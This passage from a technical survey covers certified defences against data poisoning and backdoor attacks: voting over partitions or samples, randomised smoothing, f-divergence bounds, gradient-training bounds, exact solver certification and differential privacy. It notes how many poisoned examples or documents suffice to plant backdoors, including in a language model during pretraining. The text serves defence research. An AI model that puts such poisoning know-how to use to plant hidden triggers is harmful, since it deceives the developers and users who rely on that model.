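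The share of certified test images rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10, with the same clean accuracy as before. This requires the developer to train d times as many models. *Run-Off Election* (2023), by Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, instead changes the voting rule by holding a second round between the two leading classes.

### Random samples instead of fixed parts

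Bagging is an ensemble technique that trains each model on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. If an attacker has replaced 60 of the 60,000 MNIST training images (0.1%) and each model trains on a sample of 100, a sample contains no poison with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. In the worst case, every model whose sample contains poison votes as the attacker wants, which lowers the winner's expected share of the vote by up to 9.5 percentage points and raises the runner-up's by up to 9.5 points. An expected lead of more than 19 points is therefore safe.

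This certificate concerns the expected vote over all possible samples. The developer can only estimate that vote from a finite number of models, so the certificate has a small probability of error, often 0.1%. Wang and colleagues point out that such errors accumulate as a deployed system classifies more inputs, whereas certificates from fixed parts are exact.

In their comparison of published CIFAR-10 results, methods based on fixed parts certified more than 46% of test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20. Methods based on random samples certified less than 40% and less than 25%, respectively. Some of the random methods allow a slightly more general attacker, so the results are not fully comparable.

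### Noise that hides the trigger

Voting on parts or samples assumes that one poisoned example can turn a model completely. An attacker who wants the poison to look normal can change each example only a little, and adding random noise to the training data can hide small changes. This technique is called randomised smoothing. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, apply it to backdoors as follows:

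1. Make N copies of the training set and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every example.
2. Train one model on each copy.
3. Let the N models vote on the test input. Each model adds its own fixed noise pattern to the input first, because it has only ever trained on noisy images.
4. From the votes, estimate a lower bound p_A on the winner's expected share and an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's.

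If the attacker adds a pattern δᵢ to training example i, the prediction is safe as long as

√(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a Gaussian. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the right-hand side is about 0.64. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, this does not cover even one poisoned image in which a single pixel has gone from black to white. If the attacker adds the same pattern to 100 images, its length must be below 0.064, because the limit shrinks with the square root of their number.

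The certificate applies to the test input as it arrives, with or without a trigger. It shows that the models would have given the same answer if they had been trained on the same labels, including any false ones, but without the patterns added to the images. Weber and colleagues note that the system can still be vulnerable to attacks that only flip labels.

They fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the training images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The triggers were one pixel, four pixels or a faint pattern over the whole image, each with length 0.1. The last two columns count only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model, and the ranges cover the three triggers.

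| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy without RAB | Clean accuracy with RAB | Triggered images classified correctly | Triggered images certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 93% | 93% | 40–41% | 23–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59–61% | 57% | 43% | 24–25% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 93–95% | 92% | 30–39% | 9–16% |

The method loses little clean accuracy, but the triggers are also small. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, it also has an exact version that needs no repeated training. On a small dataset of spam and legitimate email, this version certified 33% to 42% of the triggered emails that had fooled the ordinary classifier, and clean accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.4%.

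### Four limits in one certificate

RAB trains every model on the full training set, including all the poison, while bagging ignores how small the changes to each example are. BagFlip combines random samples of the training set with noise that randomly replaces feature values and labels. It measures an attack by the number of features changed, not the size of the changes. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) states that BagFlip can cover changed labels only if features and labels have the same number of possible values. Black-and-white pixels have two values, so BagFlip cannot certify against changed labels when such images fall into ten classes.

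Rose and Oprea's own framework removes this restriction. It considers an attacker who replaces training examples within four limits:

- the number of changed examples, m;
- the size of the change to each one's features, ε_f;
- the change to its label, ε_l;
- the size of the change to the test input, ε_te.

Because of the last limit, a certificate for a clean spam message extends to every marked copy within distance ε_te.

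To produce one vote, the developer draws a random sample of the training set, adds noise to its features and labels, trains a model, and classifies a noisy copy of the test input. The developer repeats this thousands of times to estimate each class's expected share of the votes.

The proof compares two probability distributions. One, ν, describes the noisy sample and noisy test input that this procedure produces from the data as received. The other, ν′, describes what it would produce from some other data within the four limits, such as the unknown clean data. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are:

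D_f(ν′‖ν) = E_ν[f(u)]

Here u is the ratio of an outcome's probability under ν′ to its probability under ν, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the distributions are identical, u is always 1, so the divergence is zero. Setting f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event.

A bound on the divergence becomes a certificate in three steps:

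1. Calculate a number τ that D_f(ν′‖ν) cannot exceed for any data within the four limits.
2. The class that a model votes for depends only on the noisy data it received, so the vote shares under ν and ν′ also differ by a divergence of at most τ.
3. Among all vote shares that close to the estimated ones, find those with the smallest lead for the winner. If the winner still leads, the prediction is certified.

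When the third step uses total variation, the attacker can move at most a share τ of the vote from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 2τ is safe.

We can add noise with σ = 0.5 to the MNIST example from bagging, assuming that the attacker can change each poisoned image by a length of at most 1. As before, 0.1% of the training images are poisoned and each sample has 100 images. For a sample with s poisoned images, the total variation distance is at most 2Φ(√s/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. This bound is 0.68 for one poisoned image and 0.84 for two. Most samples contain none, and averaging over all samples gives τ ≈ 0.066. The winner therefore needs a lead of 13 points, compared with 19 for bagging alone.

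A trigger on the test input is harder to certify against than poison alone because it reaches every model, not just those whose samples contain poison. If the attacker can also change the test input by a length of 1, the total variation distance is 0.68 even for samples without poison. The lead could then shrink by more than 100 points, so a bound based on total variation cannot certify even a unanimous vote.

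Rose and Oprea therefore also use hockey-stick divergences, for which f(u) = max(u − β, 0) − max(1 − β, 0) with a chosen β ≥ 0. Total variation is the case β = 1. Using the best values of β gives the strongest certificate that the vote shares alone can support. For a test-input change of length 1 and no poison, this certificate requires the winner to have more than 97.7% of the vote and the runner-up less than 2.3%, which is demanding but possible for easy images.

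### Results for the combined method

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Their method improved most clearly on RAB in telling handwritten ones from sevens. In this test, the poisoned images kept their correct labels, and both they and the test image could be changed by a length of up to 1. The method kept more than 45% certified accuracy when 2% of the training images were poisoned, while RAB certified almost nothing beyond 0.5%. The dataset has about 13,000 training images, so 2% is about 260 images, for which RAB would need noise about 16 times as strong as for a single poisoned image.

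This result is less impressive in absolute terms, because with only two classes, always answering "one" would give a certified accuracy of about half. The comparison with RAB shows that sampling and noise work well together, but a developer would need much higher certified accuracy to rely on the predictions.

Adding noise often did more harm than good. Without poison, plain bagging was always more accurate than bagging with noise. On MNIST, noise gave much larger certificates than plain bagging when the change to each poisoned image was limited to a length of 1, but this advantage nearly disappeared at a length of 2. Adding noise to the labels helped only on the two-class tasks. Rose and Oprea explain that an image remains recognisable when every pixel is a little noisy, while a label is the only information about what the model should learn from the example.

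### How much any method could certify

Splitting the data into smaller parts gives more votes, but eventually the parts are too small to learn from. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that this sets a limit for every defence. Let n be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify a given input correctly with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that a learner with N training examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones when classifying that input.

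Suppose two possible distributions of clean data require different answers on a given input, and the total variation distance between them is δ. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker who changes a share δ of the training set, on average, can make data from one distribution look exactly like data from the other. If δ is 1%, a learner needs at least on the order of 100 clean examples, and poisoning 1% of the training set on average makes the right answer impossible to determine.

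Wang and colleagues prove matching rates for simple problems, including one where the inputs have unrelated labels and the learner has to memorise each label. The twenty newsletters in the previous section are similar. Each makes up about 1% of the mail, so a learner needs around 100 messages to see a particular newsletter once, and an attacker who controls 1% of the training set can reverse its label.

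The conjecture can fail when labels are noisy. If a coin shows heads 51% of the time, a majority count needs about 4,100 tosses to identify the likelier side with 90% probability. For a million tosses, N/n is therefore about 244, but an attacker has to change about 10,000 tosses to reverse the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so no fixed constant can account for the difference. The number of tosses needed grows as 1/δ², much faster than the minimum of 1/δ in the general argument. The conjecture is more plausible for tasks like image recognition, where most labels are clear.

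If it holds there, Deep Partition Aggregation is optimal up to a constant factor. With about n examples in each part, there are N/n models, and most of them classify the input correctly, so an attacker must affect a fixed share of the models. The remaining way to improve the certificates is to find learners that need less data.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training the same networks with stronger data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the networks needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, and the number of poisoned examples that the vote could tolerate roughly doubled. On a traffic-sign dataset, that number more than tripled.

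### Whether the certificates are large enough

The main objection to these methods is that they certify against too few changes and reduce accuracy too much. Nine changes are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and even twice that is far fewer than attackers use in experiments. Tran and colleagues installed backdoors with 250 images. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 50 poisoned images changed the prediction on some vulnerable targets in 70% of runs.

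A missing certificate does not mean an attack would succeed. The vote count assumes that a single poisoned image can make a model trained on 1,000 images give any answer the attacker wants, which is rarely true in practice. In pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough, which suggests how many more an attacker might need than the vote count assumes. If a developer split the data among ten models, 250 documents spread evenly would put only 25 in each. An attacker who needed 250 per model would need 1,500 to control six of the ten. Nobody can certify this margin, though, because there is no proof that a cleverer attack would need as many documents.

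A certificate against 250 inserted documents would require at least 500 models, even with a unanimous vote. The 13-billion-parameter model in those experiments trained on about 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would give each about 0.5 billion, enough for a 26-million-parameter model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

Defenders also reply that better learners will raise the limits, as augmentation did. The label-only results support this, since models with good features needed very few labels. But a developer who downloads those features has to trust the data they were learned from, and the vote offers no protection if that data is poisoned.

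Rose and Oprea acknowledge that their method requires thousands of models and does not use properties of the dataset or the learner. They suggest that a learner's stability under small changes to its data could lead to tighter certificates.

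## Certificates for gradient training and their link to filtering

Voting certificates treat training as a black box, so they have to assume that one poisoned example can corrupt an entire model. Gradient descent is often less fragile, because it changes the parameters in many small steps and each example contributes only a small part of each step. A developer can therefore try to calculate how far the poison could have moved the parameters.

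Let w be the parameters that training would have reached on the clean data, and w′ those it reached on the data the developer received. As with strongly convex losses, a linear model's prediction on an input x is safe if its margin exceeds the largest possible change in its score, |(w − w′)·x|. That change is small if w and w′ are close, or if they differ only in directions orthogonal to x.

### How far poison can move gradient descent

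Suppose both runs start from the same point and take T steps of size α, each time using the average gradient over all n training examples. The attacker has replaced k examples, and no example's gradient is ever longer than a constant L. Let F be the average loss on the clean training set and F′ the average loss on the corrupted one. The runs follow

w_{t+1} = w_t − α∇F(w_t)

w′_{t+1} = w′_t − α∇F′(w′_t)

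At any point, the two average gradients share n − k terms, so they differ by at most 2Lk/n. The poison can therefore directly push the runs apart by at most 2αLk/n per step. Once the runs are apart, however, they compute gradients at different points, which could separate them further.

Convexity prevents that if the steps are small. Suppose F is convex and β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Let D be the distance between w and w′, and let g = ∇F(w) − ∇F(w′). A standard inequality for such functions is

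g·(w − w′) ≥ ‖g‖²/β

If both runs took a step on the clean loss, the squared distance between them would become

D² − 2α g·(w − w′) + α²‖g‖² ≤ D² − α(2/β − α)‖g‖²

This is no larger than D² when α ≤ 2/β. Only the poison can then increase the distance, and after T steps

‖w_T − w′_T‖ ≤ 2LkαT/n

With L = 1, n = 50,000, α = 0.1 and T = 1,000, ten replacements move the parameters by at most 0.04, and 500 replacements (1%) move them by at most 2.

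### From parameters to predictions

In the simple spam filter, a message's gradient is (p − y)x, so L is 1 if the developer scales every message to a length of at most 1. A message's score then changes by no more than the parameters do. With ten replacements, the certificate guarantees that clean training would have given the same label to every message whose spam probability is above 51% or below 49%. With 500, it covers only messages above 88% or below 12%.

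The certificate covers nothing at about 4% poison. Each step lowers the training loss by almost α‖∇F‖², and the loss can fall by at most ln 2 in total when training starts from zero weights. After 1,000 steps, the weight vector therefore has length at most about 8.4, and no score is larger than that in magnitude. The bound on the change from poisoning reaches 8.4 at about 2,100 replaced messages.

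Longer training weakens the certificate, because the bound on the change grows with αT but the bound on the scores grows only with √(αT). A penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² removes this dependence on T. Each step then shrinks the existing distance by a factor of 1 − αλ, so the distance never exceeds 2Lk/(λn). With λ = 0.01, the limits are again 0.04 and 2.

The developer can check every condition, since logistic loss is convex on any data and the scaling determines L. The result is a pointwise certificate because it covers every possible set of k replacements.

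### Why non-convex training is harder

Without convexity, one step can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + αβ. The bound becomes

‖w_T − w′_T‖ ≤ (2Lk/(βn)) · ((1 + αβ)^T − 1)

With β = 1 and ten replacements, the bound is 0.05 after 50 steps, 5.5 after 100 and about 10³⁸ after 1,000. The last value is far larger than the actual distance can be, because neither run can move more than αLT = 100 from the starting point, so the two can be at most 200 apart. But even a bound of 200 would be too large to certify any prediction.

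This growth can really happen. If two runs lie just on either side of a ridge in the loss, each moves away from the ridge, and the gap between them widens at every step until they end up in different valleys. Training a neural network may not amplify small differences this much in practice, but a proof that uses only β has to allow for it.

### Filtering instead of clipping

In the convex case, the argument requires a bound on how much the poison changes the gradient at each step. Clipping every gradient to length at most L gives a bound of 2Lε, where ε = k/n. For linear models, clipping also preserves convexity.

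A gradient filter can supply a different bound. What follows is a new derivation from the facts above, not a published theorem. Suppose the learner replaces the average gradient at every step with a robust estimate, as the algorithm of Gao and colleagues does. Consider this learner's run on the clean data and its run on the received data. If the estimate is within Cσ√ε of ∇F at every point that either run visits, the two errors together add at most 2Cσ√ε per unit of step size, so

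‖w_T − w′_T‖ ≤ 2Cσ√ε · αT

Clipping gives 2Lε · αT. Filtering is therefore tighter when

ε > C²σ²/L²

The comparison depends on the clipping threshold L. Clipping far below the usual gradient length reduces the influence of the poison, but it also reduces what the model learns from genuine examples, much like taking smaller steps. A reasonable L is the typical length of a genuine gradient. If genuine gradients vary equally in all d directions, that length is about σ√d, and the condition becomes ε > C²/d.

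With C = 1 and the 5,116 parameters of the Enron spam filter, the filtering bound would be tighter above 0.02% poison. The threshold in Sever's proof allows poison to move the mean by 0.33σ at ε = 1%. This corresponds to a C of about 3.3 and raises the crossover to 0.2%. The true constant is larger still, because Sever also removes some genuine examples.

Real gradients are less favourable to filtering because they often vary a lot in a few directions and little in the others. The ratio L²/σ² can then be far smaller than d. If it is 100, the crossover for C = 3.3 is at 11% poison, well above the roughly 3% that Sever's proof covers. The ratio would have to exceed about 360 for filtering to give the better bound at any poison rate the proof covers. The ratio also cannot be much larger than the number of training examples, so adding parameters stops helping filtering once a model has more parameters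 than training examples.

### Why the end point is not enough

Sever's theorem bounds the clean gradient at the parameters the learner returns, while the bound above covers the whole training path. This difference matters most for backdoors.

Take the linear regression with a trigger direction v along which clean inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its loss is quadratic, so gradient descent moves independently along each principal direction of the clean data. In a direction with curvature c, two filtered runs can separate by at most

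2Cσ√ε · min(αT, 1/c)

With C = σ = 1 and ε = 1%, this limit is 0.2 in ordinary directions, where the curvature is 1. Along v the curvature is 0.0001, so the limit is 2,000 if training continues indefinitely. A small gradient at the end point only limits movement to the allowance divided by the curvature, which is infinite if the clean data never vary along v. The path bound also depends on how long the poison has had to act.

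In the earlier attack on this model, 1% of the examples carried a trigger of length 1 and had labels that were 5 too high. The filter removes none of these examples. The table shows how far training moves the score of a triggered input and the path bound's limit on that movement.

| Training length αT | Shift caused by this attack | Largest shift the path bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
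| 100 | 3.1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 4.95 | 200 |

By αT = 10, the weights of the ordinary features have covered all but 0.005% of the distance to their final values. A developer who stops there gets nearly all of the useful model and only a tenth of the backdoor. An attacker who chose more extreme labels could achieve more than 0.5, but not more than 2. These limits use the spread of gradients near w*. If w* has length 1, the larger spread at the start of training adds only about 0.1. Sever's theorem gives the same guarantee for all three rows.

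### Conditions the developer cannot check

The filtering bound has stricter requirements than the clipping bound. The clean loss must be convex and smooth, and the variance condition must hold for the clean examples at every point on both paths. A developer cannot establish σ for the clean data by measuring the variance of the examples that remain after filtering, because the attacker may have deleted genuine examples with long gradients and the filter may have removed others.

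The bound covers only clean training sets whose gradients have variance at most σ², so it is not a pointwise certificate in the strict sense. The clipping bound, by contrast, covers every set within k replacements.

The filter must also succeed at every step. To guarantee a 90% chance of success over 1,000 steps using a union bound, the failure probability must be at most 0.01% per step. Sever filters only after training, so its theorem would have to be replaced by one about the estimates used during training, such as the result of Gao and colleagues.

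### Bounding every reachable parameter

For neural networks, a computer can follow the possible effects of poison through a particular training run, instead of relying on a general formula. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do this with a method called Abstract Gradient Training. It keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value the attacker could have caused:

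1. Start with an interval of zero width at each parameter's initial value.
2. For every example in the next batch, bound the gradient over all parameter values inside the intervals.
3. Add the largest effect that n poisoned examples in the batch could have in either direction. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, clip all gradients so that this effect is finite.
4. Move the ends of each interval by the most extreme possible updates, and continue with the next batch.

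After training, the method computes the range of each output for a given input over all parameters in the intervals. The prediction is certified if the predicted class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest possible score. The same check can also cover triggers of limited size by letting the input vary.

The intervals are valid but often much too wide. Suppose a single parameter has loss ½w² and lies between −1 and 1. With α = 0.1, real runs starting at the two ends would move to −0.9 and 0.9 after one step. The method ignores which gradient belongs to which parameter value, so it combines the lower end with the largest gradient and obtains an interval from −1.1 to 1.1. The width grows by 10% per step when it should shrink by 10%, so intervals can grow exponentially even on a convex loss. Sosnin and colleagues note that useful guarantees often require larger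 batches or fewer epochs than usual, and that the bounds are weaker for tasks with more than two classes.

The researchers tested small networks, including one that classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal using two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units. They first trained it without the rarest disease and then fine-tuned the dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease and might be poisoned. Even if an attacker could change about 600 labels per batch, the certified accuracy stayed at or above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning provably did not make the model less accurate. The same was true if an attacker could alter about 500 scans per batch, changing no pixel by more than 0.02.

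Protection against triggers was much weaker. Allowing each pixel of the test image to change by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy below 50%, even without poisoned training data.

The method needs only one model and typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. But on handwritten digits with possible label changes, it never certified more than Deep Partition Aggregation, which used 3,000 models. On electricity-consumption data, simulated attacks stayed well inside the bounds, which suggests that much of the apparent risk comes from the wide intervals.

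In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) extend the framework with mixed-integer programming, which gives tighter intervals but takes more computation. They also suggest combining it with voting, which could help because a bound on a model's parameters might prove that a poisoned example cannot change that model's vote.

### Exact answers for very small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loose intervals by writing the whole problem as one optimisation. Its variables include a yes-or-no choice of whether to alter each training example, the changes to the altered examples, and the model's parameters after every step. The constraints make each set of parameters follow from the previous one by gradient descent, and the objective is the damage to the final model.

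Any solution a solver finds is a working attack, and any upper limit it proves on the damage is a certificate. When an attack's damage equals that limit, the developer knows that attack is the worst possible.

This method needs so much computation that it works only on tiny problems. The experiments used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples, with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads per problem. On a set of 100 points in two interlocking half-moon shapes, the solver could prove which attack was worst only for up to five changed labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and over a billion ways to choose six.

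If the solver runs out of time, its upper limit on the damage is still valid. The earlier interval methods certified an accuracy of 0% in these experiments, so even an unfinished calculation could be more informative. The certificate applies to one random seed and one order of the data, and each poisoned example must take the place of the example it replaced. The certificate does not cover an inserted example that shifts later ones into different batches.

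### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one training example can change the probabilities of a randomised learner's results. Let S and S′ be training sets that differ in one example, and let E be any set of possible models. A learner A is (ε_DP, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^(ε_DP) · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ

for all such S, S′ and E. Here ε_DP is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the share of poison.

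With δ = 0, changing k training examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(k·ε_DP). Suppose a differentially private learner produces a model that classifies an invoice as spam in 90% of training runs. After k changes, the probability of a different answer is at most 10% times e^(k·ε_DP). This bound is below one half when k is below 1.61/ε_DP, so the majority answer is safe against 16 changes for ε_DP = 0.1 but only one for ε_DP = 1. The certificate applies to the majority over many training runs, and a single model can still give the other answer.

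*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this property to limit an attacker's success in general. The attacker tries to minimize an objective, such as the model's loss on the label the attacker wants. If the objective is never negative, changing k examples cannot reduce its expected value by more than a factor of e^(k·ε_DP). With ε_DP = 0.1, the attacker needs at least seven changes to halve the expected value and 24 to reduce it to a tenth. If δ is above zero, the guarantee is weaker, and an attacker with enough changes may be able to reduce the objective to zero.

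Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on private learners. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough examples, but they achieved less than the bounds allow, so either better attacks exist or private learners are safer than the bounds guarantee.

### Why noise removes the need for convexity

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds Gaussian noise, the combination Hong and colleagues tested. Goldblum and colleagues explain that when poisoned gradients point in a different direction from the clean ones, the noise reduces the effect of that difference.

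Noise also avoids the exponential growth. Suppose the clean and corrupted runs have reached the same parameters. Their next gradients differ slightly, but the noise makes the two distributions over next parameters overlap heavily. Wherever they overlap, the runs can again be treated as having reached the same point. The small differences in probability add up over the steps in a controlled way, whatever the shape of the loss.

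Rose and Oprea credit Liu and colleagues (2023) with extending the bounds of Ma and colleagues to individual predictions for this kind of training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues' analysis does not account for the larger shift in the gradient when a batch contains several poisoned examples. The 2026 paper derives a corrected version and a tighter method, which tracks the smallest valid δ for every ε_DP instead of a single pair (ε_DP, δ). This curve loses less information when a developer combines many noisy steps.

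The paper's experiments fine-tuned ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for eight epochs. The batches had 128 images on average, the clipping length was 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 3. With these settings, training behaves almost like a single release of data with Gaussian noise, which allows a rough calculation. Over about 3,125 steps, adding or removing R images shifts the outcome by

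R · √3125 · (128/50,000) / 3 ≈ 0.048R

standard deviations. A class that wins 90% of the vote is 1.28 standard deviations above one half, so its win is safe against about 26 changes. At 99.9% it is safe against about 64.

Proving such vote shares takes many models. If the certificate is allowed a 0.1% chance of failing, proving a 90% share requires 66 models, all in agreement, and proving a 99.9% share requires nearly 7,000. The certificate also does not cover poison in ImageNet, on which the network was pretrained.

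The same accounting can cover a trigger if the developer also adds noise to the test image. If the trigger's length equals the standard deviation of that noise, the safe number of training changes at a 90% vote falls from 26 to about 16. The certificate then covers training and test-time changes together, but only for small triggers.

It also works with partitioned training. Suppose 100 models, each trained on its own part of the data, classify noisy copies of a test image, and the winning class gets 95% of the vote. Five inserted training images can affect at most five models. If the attacker also adds a trigger whose length equals the standard deviation of the noise, the winning class keeps at least about 70% of the vote.

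### Filtering with noise

A filter could replace clipping here too. This is another new derivation, and it needs the variance condition but not convexity. At any given parameters, the filtered gradients from the clean and the received data differ by at most 2Cσ√ε. If the learner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate, T steps shift the outcome by at most

2Cσ√(εT)/s

standard deviations. For C = σ = 1, ε = 1% and T = 100, protecting a 90% vote requires s to be at least about 1.6. Clipping at σ√d would require about 11 for a model with 5,000 parameters, so the filter reduces the necessary noise by a factor of seven in this favourable case.

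The noise is still large. Across 5,000 coordinates, its length is about 110 in each step, compared with about 70 for a typical genuine gradient and usually much less for the average gradient. The result would also not count as differential privacy, which has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those whose gradients violate the variance condition.
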